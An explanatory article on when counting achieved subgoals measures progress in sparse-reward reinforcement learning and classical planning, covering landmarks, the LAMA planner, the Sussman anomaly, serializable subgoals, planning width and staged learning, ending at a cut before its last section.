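# Counting achieved subgoals as a measure of progress in sparse-reward tasks

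## What is a sparse-reward task, and what does it mean to split it into ordered subgoals?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Many tasks give a reward only when the agent completes the whole task. Until then, it receives nothing, and its near misses score the same as its worst failures. A common remedy is to split the task into subgoals, which are conditions that a program or a person can check along the way, and to measure progress by counting how many the agent has achieved. Researchers use this count to train agents, steer planning programs and score attempts on benchmarks.

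### The basic terms

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, written $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, each of which describes the situation at one moment. In a maze, a state might include the agent's position and which doors are open. $A$ is the set of actions, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything from the past that still matters. After each action $a_t$, the environment returns a single number, the reward $r_t$.

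One attempt at the task, which the literature often calls an episode, produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$, the sequence of states and actions from start to end. The agent chooses its actions by a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

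$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast a reward loses value with delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 for the hundredth action adds about 0.37 to the return. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return.

### Why a near miss earns nothing

Papers often use the phrase "sparse reward" without defining it. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines it using a graph of the task, with states as points and possible transitions as arrows. The reward density is the share of arrows that give more than the base reward, which is usually zero. Rewards are sparse when this density is above zero but far below 1. The definition sets no threshold, so it can rank tasks by sparsity but cannot classify them as sparse or dense.

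Work on subgoals mostly concerns the strictest case, in which the only reward comes at the end. In *Learning from Trajectories via Subgoal Discovery*, Paul, van Baar and Roy-Chowdhury (2019) give their agents a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Every failed attempt then has a return of 0, which shows that the attempt failed but doesn't rank it against other failures. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* that a language model that solves dozens of subproblems but fails the last one gets the same zero as one that wrote nonsense.

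Sparse rewards are a bigger problem in longer tasks. Suppose a task has $n$ parts, and the agent completes each with probability $p$ if it has completed the ones before. It finishes the whole task with probability $p^n$. At $p = 1/2$, it finishes a four-part task once in 16 attempts on average, and a twenty-part task about once in a million. In a long simulated task, Fu and colleagues needed more than 12 million samples to see a single success.

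Near misses, attempts that achieve at least one subgoal but fail the task, can make up a large part of what an agent produces. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Throughout training, between 39% and 47% of its attempts were near misses, and fewer than 27% succeeded. The researchers conclude that over 73% of the attempts gave no learning signal, which is slightly too strong. Their training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task, so when a group contains a success, every action in its failed attempts becomes less likely. For near misses this is mostly harmful, because correct early actions are penalized for a later mistake. At the peak, more than 40% of the actions that the agent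 repeated in identical states were rewarded in some attempts and penalized in others.

Sparsity is a poor measure of how hard a task is. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small task with 101 transitions, three of which reach the goal and earn a reward, and then removed up to four of the unrewarded transitions. Each removal slightly raised the reward density, but an agent moving at random reached the goal less often. They think it matters more whether the unavoidable parts of the task earn any reward. They define a bottleneck as a smallest set of transitions whose removal would cut the start off from the goal, and say that it has "zero-incentive dynamics" if crossing it earns no reward. A locked door on the only route to the goal is a bottleneck of this kind.

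### A key, a door, a box and a mark

In DoorKey, a task from the widely used MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds, the agent must pick up a key, open a door and walk to a green square. According to *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent gets no reward for picking up the key or opening the door, only for reaching the green square.

The agent starts in a room with a key. A locked door leads to a second room, which holds a box and a mark on the floor. The agent can carry one thing at a time, so it has to put the key down before it can lift the box. The environment pays 1 when the agent puts the box on the mark and 0 for every other action, and it stops the attempt after 100 steps. The task has four subgoals:

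1. The agent has picked up the key.
2. The agent has opened the door.
3. The agent has picked up the box.
4. The agent has put the box on the mark.

The subgoal count $k$ is the number of these subgoals that the agent has achieved in an attempt, and the progress fraction is $k/n$, here $k/4$. A subgoal stays in the count once the agent has achieved it, so $k$ is still 4 at the end of a successful attempt even though the agent no longer holds the key. Counting also requires a subgoal detector, which decides whether the agent has achieved each subgoal. The detector can be code, a trained model or a person; in a grid world, a few lines of code that read the grid are enough.

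| Attempt | What happens | $k$ | $k/4$ | Return at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent circles the first room until step 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | It takes the key at step 12, opens the door at step 20 and lifts the box at step 31, then carries the box about until step 100 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | It does the same as in B up to step 31, then puts the box on the mark at step 40 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |

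Attempts A and B have the same return but different subgoal counts. B and C start with the same 31 actions, which earn credit in C but not in B. The fraction 0.75 means that three of the four subgoals were achieved, which may not be three quarters of the work.

Task success means that the agent did the whole job as intended, and it is judged separately from the number of subgoals achieved. In this example the last subgoal is the task's own goal, so $k = 4$ exactly when the environment gives the reward. When the test of success is not part of the subgoal list, an agent can achieve every subgoal and still fail the task, or succeed without achieving them all.

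### What the order adds

Each subgoal in the example needs the ones before it. The door will not open without the key, and the box is behind the door. A count of 3 can therefore only mean the key, the door and the box, and it also determines the next subgoal. Four subgoals in a strict chain allow five records, one for each value of $k$. If they could be achieved in any order, there would be sixteen, and a count of 2 could mean any of six pairs.

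Fu and colleagues' training tasks include two extremes of subgoal ordering. In one, the model solves several unrelated arithmetic puzzles. In the other, it applies a list of operations, such as rotations and reflections, to a matrix, and must perform each correctly before it can go on to the next. If the model has completed three subgoals, we know how far along the list it is in the second task, but only how many puzzles it has solved in the first. Many real tasks fall somewhere between. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) call a single chain of subgoals totally ordered, and a set of subgoals partially ordered if the agent can take different routes through it.

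Researchers also define subgoals differently. Okudo and Yamada define a subgoal as a state that is the goal of one of the smaller tasks making up the whole task. Paul and colleagues divide all the states into groups that successful trajectories pass through in order, and an agent achieves a subgoal when it moves from one group to the next. Wang and colleagues tie a subgoal to a transition, such as the action that picks up an object. All three definitions fit the idea of a subgoal as a checkable condition on the world.

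One origin of the idea is classical planning, where a program is given a full description of the available actions and works out a sequence that reaches the goal. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan. If a plan has to lift a block that has another on top of it, then "nothing is on this block" is a landmark, and it comes before "the hand holds this block". The paper uses landmarks and their orderings to split a planning task into smaller ones.

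*MIRA* (2026) traces subgoals in reinforcement learning to hierarchical methods, especially the options framework of Richard Sutton and colleagues. An option consists of a rule for when a behaviour may start, a policy to follow and a rule for when to stop. The stopping rule serves as a subgoal. Another source is reward shaping, which adds rewards to those the task already gives. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that one form of reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

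### Three uses of the count

The same number $k$ can do three quite different jobs, and a mistake in it has different consequences in each.

The simplest way to use the count as a training reward is to give the agent 1 each time $k$ goes up. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final count, so attempt B gets 3 and attempt A gets 0, and training now favors B. The rewards can also differ between subgoals. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) uses a version of DoorKey that gives 0.2 for the key, 0.4 for the door and 1 for the goal, plus small rewards for moving closer to the next of these. Okudo and Yamada instead give each moment of an attempt a score equal to a constant times the number of subgoals achieved so far, and derive the extra reward from changes in that score. In all these schemes the count changes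 what the agent learns to do, so errors in the count also affect what it learns.

A planner can use a count of achieved subgoals to guide its search without learning anything. It explores possible sequences of actions in its model of the task and has to choose which state to examine next. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes a planner that favours states it can reach with many landmarks already achieved, and uses the number still missing to estimate the distance to the goal. LAMA also uses a second estimate that isn't based on landmarks. It keeps a separate queue of candidate states for each estimate and alternates between them. LAMA won its track of the 2008 International Planning Competition. A misleading count does less harm in this setting. It can waste time or lead to a longer plan, but the planner still accepts only sequences of actions that end in a goal state.

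Benchmarks often score an attempt by its progress fraction and report this next to the success rate. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, each task has conditions arranged in a graph of prerequisites, and an attempt's partial score is the fraction of conditions the agent meets. A condition also counts as failed if its prerequisite failed. Only a score of 1 counts as success, so the partial score cannot raise the success rate. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, reports a similar score called Goal Completion. Its agents may receive new instructions partway through a task, but the benchmark fixes the list of subgoals beforehand. If a second job interrupts the first, the list has three entries: the first job up to the interruption, the second job, and the rest of the first. Such scores have no effect on the agent, but readers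 may mistake a high average for a sign that the agent nearly succeeds.

### Subgoals and the steps of an argument

When a language model writes out its reasoning, a trainer can reward the final answer or grade the steps along the way. Grading the steps is easy to confuse with counting subgoals. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines an outcome reward model as one that evaluates the whole response, and a process reward model as one that evaluates each step separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the total process reward as a sum over the steps, with each step's grade depending on the problem and the reasoning so far.

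Process rewards and subgoal counts both give credit before the task ends. A process reward usually grades whether a step is logically correct, while a subgoal count records whether a condition now holds, however the agent achieved it. Fu and colleagues give the example of two different proofs of the same lemma. Both reach the same point, because later steps can use the lemma without its proof. A model can also write ten correct equations that bring it no closer to a solution. A process reward would credit each equation, but the subgoal count would not increase. Fu and colleagues argue against training on correctness alone partly because correct steps may have little to do with solving the problem.

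Process reward models are harder to distinguish from subgoal counts when the steps are physical or software actions. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes robotics and software agents among the models' applications. In the grid world, a process reward model might score all 100 moves of attempt B, including the 69 that the agent spent carrying the box around. The subgoal count for the same attempt changes only three times, at steps 12, 20 and 31.

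## When does the number of achieved subgoals measure progress?

In attempt B the agent took the key, opened the door and lifted the box, and its subgoal count rose to 3. Whether that is progress depends on how the subgoals fit the task. For the same grid world, one could write a list of subgoals for which the count falls during a perfect attempt, or reaches its maximum before the task is finished.

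### Conditions on the list

For the count to measure progress, every solution must pass through each subgoal. The grid world meets this condition because the locked door is the only way into the second room. If there were a hole in the wall between the rooms, an agent could walk through it, lift the box and put it on the mark, finishing the task with a count of 2. While in the hole, the agent would have a count of 0, although it may well be further along than an agent that has just picked up the key.

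Each subgoal must also depend on the ones before it. If the box started in the first room, next to the key, all four subgoals would still be unavoidable, but the agent could pick up the box before the key. A count of 1 could then mean that the agent had picked up either one. An agent that picked up the box first would have to put it down to pick up the key.

A subgoal has to stay achieved once the agent achieves it, which is why the list has "has picked up the key" and not "is holding the key". If the whole list were in the present tense, the count in the successful attempt C would rise from 0 to 1 to 2, fall to 1 when the agent puts the key down, and return to 2 when it lifts the box. Even a perfect attempt would end at 2 out of 4, because only "the door is open" and "the box is on the mark" would still be true at the end.

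Because a subgoal still counts after the agent undoes it, the count depends on the history of the attempt. If the agent picks up the key, puts it back and returns to its starting square, the grid is exactly as it was at the start, but the count is now 1. For the count to be a function of the state, as the Markov property requires, the state has to include a record of the subgoals achieved so far.

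Finally, the last subgoal must be task success itself, as it is in the grid world. If the person who set the task also wanted the door shut afterwards, an agent could reach a count of 4 without completing the task.

### What the conditions guarantee

Under these conditions, every successful attempt takes the count through $0, 1, 2, \ldots, n$ in order. Let $t_i$ be the moment at which the attempt first achieves subgoal $i$. No solution avoids a subgoal, so every $t_i$ exists. Each subgoal needs the one before it, so $t_1 < t_2 < \cdots < t_n$. The count at time $t$ is

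$$k(t) = |\{\, i : t_i \le t \,\}|,$$

which never falls and reaches $n$ at $t_n$, the moment of success.

It also follows that an attempt with count $k$ must still achieve the other $n-k$ subgoals to succeed. No single action achieves two of them, so the attempt needs at least $n-k$ more actions. This bound is weak, since at step 31 of attempt C it was one action and the agent took nine.

### Why three quarters of the subgoals may not be three quarters of the task

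The argument above doesn't require each subgoal to take the same number of steps. In attempt C the four subgoals took similar numbers of steps (12, 8, 11 and 9) only because of how the rooms are laid out. If the mark were 60 steps from the box, the agent would reach a count of 3 after 31 of 91 steps, about a third of the way.

Nor are the steps equally hard. Suppose an agent achieves each of the first three subgoals with probability 0.9, given the ones before, but the last with probability only 0.1. At $k = 3$ the progress fraction is 0.75 and the chance of success is 0.1. In general, if $p_i$ is the probability of achieving subgoal $i$ after the earlier ones, the chance of success from count $k$ is

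$$p_{k+1} \times p_{k+2} \times \cdots \times p_n .$$

These probabilities depend on the agent's policy and change as it learns, while $k/n$ stays the same. The fraction is also wrong as a probability of success at the start of an episode, when it is 0 even for agents that usually succeed.

The count is an ordinal scale, which puts stages in order without giving the distances between them. Averaging counts treats them as an interval scale, which has equal units, like temperature in degrees Celsius. This can change which agent looks better. Suppose agent X always stops at a count of 2, while agent Y stops at 0 half the time and at 3 the other half. X has the higher average count, 2 against 1.5. But if the key, the door and the box come at steps 12, 20 and 80 of the route, X averages 20 steps and Y averages 40. The share of attempts that reach each subgoal doesn't depend on the distances assigned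 between subgoals. All of X's attempts open the door, against half of Y's, and only Y ever lifts the box.

A higher count means that the agent has reached a later stage, but not necessarily that it is closer to finishing. An agent standing at the door with the key has a count of 1. Another that has opened the door and then wandered back to the far corner has a count of 2, but it may need more steps to finish than the first.

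### Landmarks

A subgoal that every solution passes through is called a landmark in classical planning. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a planning task by a set of actions, a set of facts $I$ that are true at the start and a set of goal facts $G$. A fact $L$ is a landmark if, for every sequence of actions $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ that leads from $I$ to a state containing $G$, $L$ is true at the start or after one of the actions. The starting facts and the goal facts are trivially landmarks. If the task has no solution, every other fact is a landmark too, because no plan could avoid it.

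Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, and no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. The proof can use the fact that in a task with no solution, every fact counts as a landmark. We can add to any planning task a new fact that is false at the start and that no action can make true. If the task has a solution, that solution never makes the new fact true, so the fact isn't a landmark. If the task has no solution, the new fact is a landmark. A fast test for landmarks would therefore also be a fast test for whether a plan exists, a problem that is itself PSPACE-complete.

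Planners avoid this problem by using tests that may miss landmarks. Richter and Westphal describe the test that Hoffmann and colleagues use. To test a fact, the planner deletes every action that could make it true and assumes that facts never become false again, which makes planning much easier. If the goal is still unreachable, the fact is a landmark. In the grid world, deleting "pick up the key" leaves the door permanently locked, so "the agent holds the key" passes the test. The test can miss a landmark, however, when the goal is reachable without those actions only because of the assumption.

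An automatic search for landmarks may produce a longer list than a person would write. Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-up Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search with Landmarks (extended version)*, give the example of a corridor with a lock at one end and a key at the other. The goal is only to open the lock, but the extracted landmarks also include holding the key and standing in every cell of the corridor.

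One of their corridors has six cells, and the agent starts in the third cell from the lock. There are eight conditions to count: the six positions, the key and the lock. The count starts at 1 for the starting position. It rises to 5 as the agent walks to the far end and takes the key, stays there for three steps as the agent walks back over cells it has already visited, and then rises to 8. The agent is on the shortest route throughout. If only the key and the lock were listed, the count would be 1 for the whole walk back. All these conditions are unavoidable, and nothing in the task makes either list more correct, so 5/8 and 1/2 are equally good descriptions of the moment when the agent takes the key.

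### Orderings between landmarks

One landmark can come before another in several ways. Richter and Westphal call an ordering natural if the earlier landmark is true at some time before the later one. For example, the agent holds the key at some point before the box is on the mark. An ordering is necessary if the earlier landmark is always true immediately before the later one becomes true. For example, the agent always holds the box just before it comes to rest on the mark.

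A greedy-necessary ordering requires this only the first time the later landmark is achieved. If an unlocked door can be shut and reopened without the key, then "holding the key" comes before "door open" in the greedy-necessary sense but not in the necessary one. Hoffmann and colleagues use greedy-necessary orderings because they care about what happens on the way from the start. They assume that each landmark has to be achieved only once, and the earlier the better, but they admit that this isn't always justified. It isn't justified in the grid world, because the agent's hand must be empty when it takes the key and again when it lifts the box.

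An ordering that puts $X$ before $Y$ is reasonable if an agent that achieved $Y$ first would have to destroy $Y$ to achieve $X$, and then achieve $Y$ again. A valid plan can ignore reasonable orderings, and sometimes no plan can follow them all, because they can form a cycle.

### Counting what is needed again

In LAMA, Richter and Westphal's planner, the number of missing landmarks also includes those that an attempt has reached but needs again. For a state $s$ reached by a path $\pi$, the count is

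$$h(s, \pi) = \bigl|\,(L \setminus \text{Accepted}(s,\pi)) \cup \text{ReqAgain}(s,\pi)\,\bigr| .$$

Here $L$ is the set of landmarks the planner has found. LAMA accepts a landmark when it is true and LAMA had already accepted every landmark ordered before it by the previous state. Once accepted, a landmark stays accepted. An accepted landmark is "required again" if it is now false and either belongs to the goal or must be true immediately before some landmark that LAMA hasn't yet accepted is first achieved.

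Suppose LAMA finds five landmarks in the grid world: the hand is empty, the agent holds the key, the door is open, the agent holds the box, and the box is on the mark. (A real run would probably add positions.) The table compares LAMA's count with the number of subgoals on the list of four that the agent has not yet achieved.

| Situation | Missing subgoals, $4-k$ | Landmarks not yet accepted | Required again | LAMA's count |
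|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | none | 4 |
| The agent holds the key | 3 | 3 | empty hand | 4 |
| It drops the key before opening the door | 3 | 3 | key in hand | 4 |
| It has opened the door and still holds the key | 2 | 2 | empty hand | 3 |
| It has put the key down after opening the door | 2 | 2 | none | 2 |
| It holds the box | 1 | 1 | none | 1 |
| The box is on the mark | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

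If an agent picks up the key and drops it again, it has made no progress. LAMA's count returns to its starting value, but the subgoal count still includes the key. LAMA also counts putting the key down after the door is open, a step that every solution needs and that the list of four subgoals omits. But LAMA's count doesn't improve when the agent first picks up the key, because the agent gains one landmark and loses another, its empty hand, so a search guided only by this count would not favor picking up the key.

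LAMA's count can also be above zero when the task is done. This happens when a plan breaks a reasonable ordering, so the planner never accepts some landmark even though the goal is true. LAMA therefore checks the goal separately.

Richter and Westphal measured how much the count helps on the 270 tasks of the 2008 planning competition, where a planner earns up to one point per task, with more points for lower-cost plans. Adding the landmark count to a search that already used another distance estimate raised the total score from 220 to 229 when the planner ignored action costs, and from 201 to 227 when both estimates included them. The landmark count alone was not competitive. It evidently carries some information about distance, and it helped most where the other estimate performed badly.

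Using landmarks as compulsory intermediate goals is riskier. Hoffmann and colleagues' method gives an ordinary planner the earliest landmarks as its goal, removes each landmark once the planner has achieved it, and repeats. When no landmarks remain, the planner still has to plan for the original goal, because goal facts that it achieved earlier may be false again. In their tests on eight kinds of task, the method made two versions of the FF planner consistently faster, though the plans were usually slightly longer. Richter and Westphal later tried the method with the Fast Downward planner on the competition tasks of 1998 to 2006, and on average it did worse than Fast Downward without landmarks. One reason they give is that the method keeps switching between parts of the task that interfere with each other.

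### The Sussman anomaly

The standard example of such interference comes from the blocks world, in which an agent moves one block at a time between stacks on a table. In the problem known as the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, block C starts on top of A, and B stands alone. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Sussman's *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* presented HACKER, a program that keeps a library of procedures and improves with practice. HACKER first planned as if such goals were independent, then tried to repair the plan when they interfered.

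The agent has to undo whichever goal it achieves first. If it puts A on B, it can't lift B onto C without taking A off again. Putting B on C first leaves A at the bottom of a stack of three, so the agent has to take B off C to reach A.

| Route | Moves | Goals true after each move |
|---|---|---|
| A on B first | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 |
| B on C first | B onto C, B to table, C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 1, 0, 0, 1, 2 |
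| Shortest | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 0, 1, 2 |

At the start, the agent is three moves from achieving both goals. If it puts B on C first, it achieves one goal but is then four moves away. The shortest route begins with a move that achieves neither goal. *BLOCKS WORLD* lists this route as six steps, counting each lift and each release separately. It describes the agent as interleaving the two goals by clearing A to start on the first, completing the second, and then returning to finish the first.

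Keeping achieved goals in the count even after they are undone doesn't help. On the first route, the agent has achieved each goal at least once by its fourth move, so the count would be two out of two while A is still on the table. The list violates the condition that its last entry be task success, because the task succeeds only when both goals are true at the same time.

LAMA's rule for accepting landmarks handles this case rather well. "Nothing is on A" is a landmark because the agent has to lift A. It comes before "B on C" in a reasonable ordering, because C has to be clear before the agent can lift it off A. "B on C" comes before "A on B" for the reason already given. With only these three landmarks, the count starts at 3. If the agent puts B on C first, LAMA doesn't accept that landmark, because A hasn't been cleared yet, and the count stays at 3. If the agent clears A and then puts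 A on B, the count falls to 2 and stays there. The count falls steadily from 3 to 0 only on the shortest route.

### Serializable subgoals

Serializable subgoals avoid this trouble. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, defines subgoals as serializable if a solver can satisfy them in some order without ever needing to violate one it has already satisfied. Korf calls this a necessary condition for means-ends analysis, the method of the early General Problem Solver program, which works through subgoals one at a time.

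Whether an agent has to undo achieved subgoals can depend on the list of subgoals as much as on the task. Korf points out that the interference in block stacking comes from the subgoals people chose. If the list also includes the subgoal that the bottom block of the desired stack is on the table, the agent can build any stack from the bottom up. In the Sussman anomaly, the list becomes "C on the table", "B on C", "A on B", and an agent that follows this order never has to undo anything.

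For Rubik's Cube, no such repair was known. Once some of the small cubes are in place, a solver generally has to move them to position the others, and according to Korf every published solution did so. Korf tested whether counting them might still give a rough idea of progress. The version with two small cubes along each edge has 3,674,160 states, few enough for a computer to work out the shortest distance from each one to the goal. The average distance is 8.76 moves and the greatest is 11. Korf then computed four plausible measures for the states:

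- the number of small cubes in the correct position and orientation
- the same, but with separate points for position and orientation
- the number of neighbouring pairs that are correct relative to each other
- the sum, over the small cubes, of the moves each would need if it were alone

None of the four measures correlated positively with progress. For almost every value of every measure, the average distance to the goal was within 10% of 8.76. The main exceptions were states that scored close to the solved cube, and these were further from the goal than average. The result concerns only four measures on one puzzle, but it covers the whole state space. It shows that a count of satisfied subgoals isn't always even a rough measure of progress.

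A count can still measure how far a particular solver has got. Korf's program learns macros, fixed sequences of moves that may disturb earlier subgoals but restore them by the end and satisfy one more. It applies one macro for each subgoal in a fixed order. After three macros, the first three subgoals hold, and the number of subgoals remaining equals the number of macros left. The count may drop during a macro without anything having gone wrong. Korf proves that the resulting solution is at most $n$ times as long as the shortest one, where $n$ is the number of subgoals. The solver's progress is therefore not the same as the shortest distance to the goal. Not every problem has the structure this method needs, and *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability* shows that checking for it is PSPACE-complete too.

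Korf's definition requires only that the solver *can* avoid undoing earlier subgoals. A solver that achieves a subgoal in the wrong way may still have to undo it to reach the next one. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* describes a stricter property called trivial serializability. Two goals are trivially serializable, relative to a class of partial plans, if every plan of that class for one goal can be extended to a plan for both. The solver can then use any of those plans for the first goal.

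Korf also notes that, in principle, every solvable problem has a serializable list of subgoals. The list could be the single subgoal "the task is done", which is no help, or the series "one move closer to the goal", "two moves closer" and so on. The series would measure progress perfectly, but for Rubik's Cube Korf knew no way to check whether its subgoals had been achieved except by exhaustive search or a table of all the answers.

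### How hard each step is

Other lists fall between these extremes and leave some work to the agent, and it would be useful to know how much. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* introduced a measure called width, along with a simple search, IW($w$). The search tries short action sequences before long ones and abandons any state that doesn't make some combination of at most $w$ facts true for the first time. In a task with $N$ facts, it explores at most about $N^w$ states. For 100 facts, that limit is about 100 states at $w = 1$, 10,000 at $w = 2$ and a million at $w = 3$.

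A task has width at most $w$ if a chain of such combinations leads from the start to the goal, and any shortest plan for one combination becomes a shortest plan for the next by adding a single action. Walking to the key and lifting it has width 1, because the chain can consist of single facts: the agent is in this cell, then in the next, and finally holds the key. *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2020) reports that most planning problems have low width when the goal is a single fact. Lipovetzky and Geffner had split the tasks of past planning competitions into 37,921 such problems, and the search with $w = 2$ solved more than 88% of them.

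Tasks with several goals are often much harder, and the choice of subgoals matters in them. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) defines a serialization as a rule that gives, for any state, the later states that count as the next subgoal, without ever forming a cycle. The serialization splits the task into smaller problems, each of which is to get from the current state to a subgoal state or the goal. Its width is the largest width among the smaller problems that can arise. A good serialization has low width, so a solver can reach each subgoal by a short search and never has to backtrack.

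In their example, an agent on a grid has to carry packages, one at a time, to a target cell. The table gives the width for different choices of subgoal.

| Subgoals | One package | Any number of packages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | unbounded |
| The agent holds a package | 1 | unbounded |
| One fewer package left to deliver | 2 | 2 |
| Both of the above | 1 | 1 |
| Both, plus each step toward the nearest package or, with a package in hand, toward the target | 0 | 0 |

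Without subgoals, the width grows with the number of packages, because the search has to keep track of all those already delivered. Counting deliveries removes that need. Adding "the agent holds a package" as a subgoal makes each delivery easier, but without the delivery count the width still grows with the number of packages. Bonet and Geffner also try a version in which picking up a package and putting it down anywhere are both subgoals. This isn't a valid serialization, because an agent could keep reaching subgoals forever by picking up and putting down the same package.

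In the last row, every smaller problem takes a single action. Bonet and Geffner prove that a serialization of width zero is the same as a policy that solves the task. Each increase in the count is then one correct move, and whoever wrote the subgoals has already solved the problem. A finer list of subgoals therefore shifts more of the work from the agent to the list's author.

A problem with low width can still take many steps, because width limits only the difficulty of the hardest step. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, a simple rule gives the right move at every point, so the width is zero. But a tower of $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is more than a million for 20 disks. The width is infinite if the subgoals can lead the agent into a dead end.

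### Chains, partial orders and alternative routes

When the subgoals form a single chain, the count leaves out only what happens between one subgoal and the next. For example, it is the same for an agent one step from the box and an agent walking in circles.

When the subgoals are only partially ordered, the count also doesn't show which ones the agent has achieved. Suppose the door has two locks, and the agent has to fetch a red key and a blue key in either order. Every successful attempt still takes the count from 0 to $n$, as long as the other conditions hold. But if the red key lies at the agent's feet and the blue one at the end of a maze, two attempts with a count of 1 may have very different amounts of work left. One attempt is clearly ahead of another only if it has achieved every subgoal the other has and at least one more. If one agent has only the blue key, and another has the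 red key and has achieved some other easy subgoal, their counts are 1 and 2, but neither is clearly ahead. The count loses less information when the subgoals are interchangeable. In the delivery task, the number of packages left describes most of what matters, and Bonet and Geffner's serialization uses that number.

Alternative routes are a bigger problem, because a subgoal on only one of them is not a landmark. Richter and Westphal give the example of a box that must travel by air between two cities when two planes are available. Neither "the box is in plane 1" nor "the box is in plane 2" is a landmark, because the box can take the other plane. But "the box is in plane 1 or plane 2" is a landmark, which they call disjunctive. LAMA uses disjunctive landmarks, but limits each one to four facts of the same kind to keep the number of landmarks down.

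In the grid world with a hole in the wall, one could replace the key and door subgoals with "the agent has entered the second room". The list then has three subgoals instead of four, and every solution again includes all of them. But an agent holding the key at the door then has a count of 0, the same as an agent that hasn't moved. One could instead keep a separate list for each route and use the higher progress fraction. But the route through the hole would have three subgoals (entering the second room, the box and the mark) and the route through the door four, so an agent that enters through the hole would score 1/3 and an agent that opens the door 1/2, although both have the same work left.

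## How much faster does an agent learn when each subgoal is rewarded?

Suppose a task has four stages, and an agent acting at random completes each stage once in 10 tries. It completes all four in one attempt only once in 10,000. If only the finished task earns a reward, the agent needs about 10,000 attempts to see its first one. If each stage earns a reward, the agent can learn the first stage in about 10 attempts. It then reaches the second stage every time and needs about 10 more attempts to learn that one, and so on, which makes about 40 in all. (The exact average is 37, because an attempt that completes a new stage goes straight on to the next.)

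If a task has $n$ stages and an agent has a chance $p$ of completing each, its first full success takes $1/p^n$ attempts on average without stage rewards and about $n/p$ with them. When $p = 0.1$, adding a fifth stage to a four-stage task raises the average from 10,000 attempts to 100,000 without stage rewards, and from about 40 to 50 with them.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The figure of 40 attempts is correct only if the agent masters each stage after one success. If it later completes each learned stage only 90% of the time, some attempts end before they reach the stage it is working on, and the total rises to about 47. If it needs 100 successes to learn a stage, the total could reach 4,000, which is still fewer than the 10,000 attempts needed for a single success without subgoal rewards.

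Whether the stages are equally hard matters more. Suppose random actions complete each of three stages half the time and the fourth once in 1,000 tries. The agent then needs about 8,000 attempts without stage rewards and about 1,000 with them, so the rewards reduce the number of attempts by a factor of 8 instead of 250. Rewarding the three easy stages brings the agent to the hard one every time, but it still has to complete that stage by luck.

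The arithmetic also depends on two assumptions that are not generally true: that every way of completing a stage leaves the agent equally well placed for the next, and that an agent without rewards learns nothing from its failures.

Montezuma's Revenge is a well-known example, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in a series of dangerous rooms. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb up a third ladder. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of completing each of these five stages. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

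Salimans and Chen also had the agent learn one stage at a time, but without rewarding the stages, so the same arithmetic applies. They recorded one successful game and first started the agent right in front of the key, where a single jump was enough. Once the agent had learned this, they moved the starting point back a little, and kept doing so until it could play from the beginning.

The speedup has been measured in a toy task, a row of $N$ states along a cliff. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it over the edge, and the agent gets a reward only at the end of the row. An agent that always starts at the beginning needs on the order of $2^N$ steps to find the reward. If its starting point is moved during training, it needs on the order of $N^2$, because it spends about $N$ steps on each of $N$ states. For 20 states, that is roughly a million steps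 versus 400, ignoring constant factors.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent eventually scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the recorded demonstration. When it started from an earlier point, the agent generally couldn't reach the exact later states it had practised from, so it had to apply what it had learned to similar states. This worked well in Montezuma's Revenge but much less well in two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

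### How far a reward has to travel

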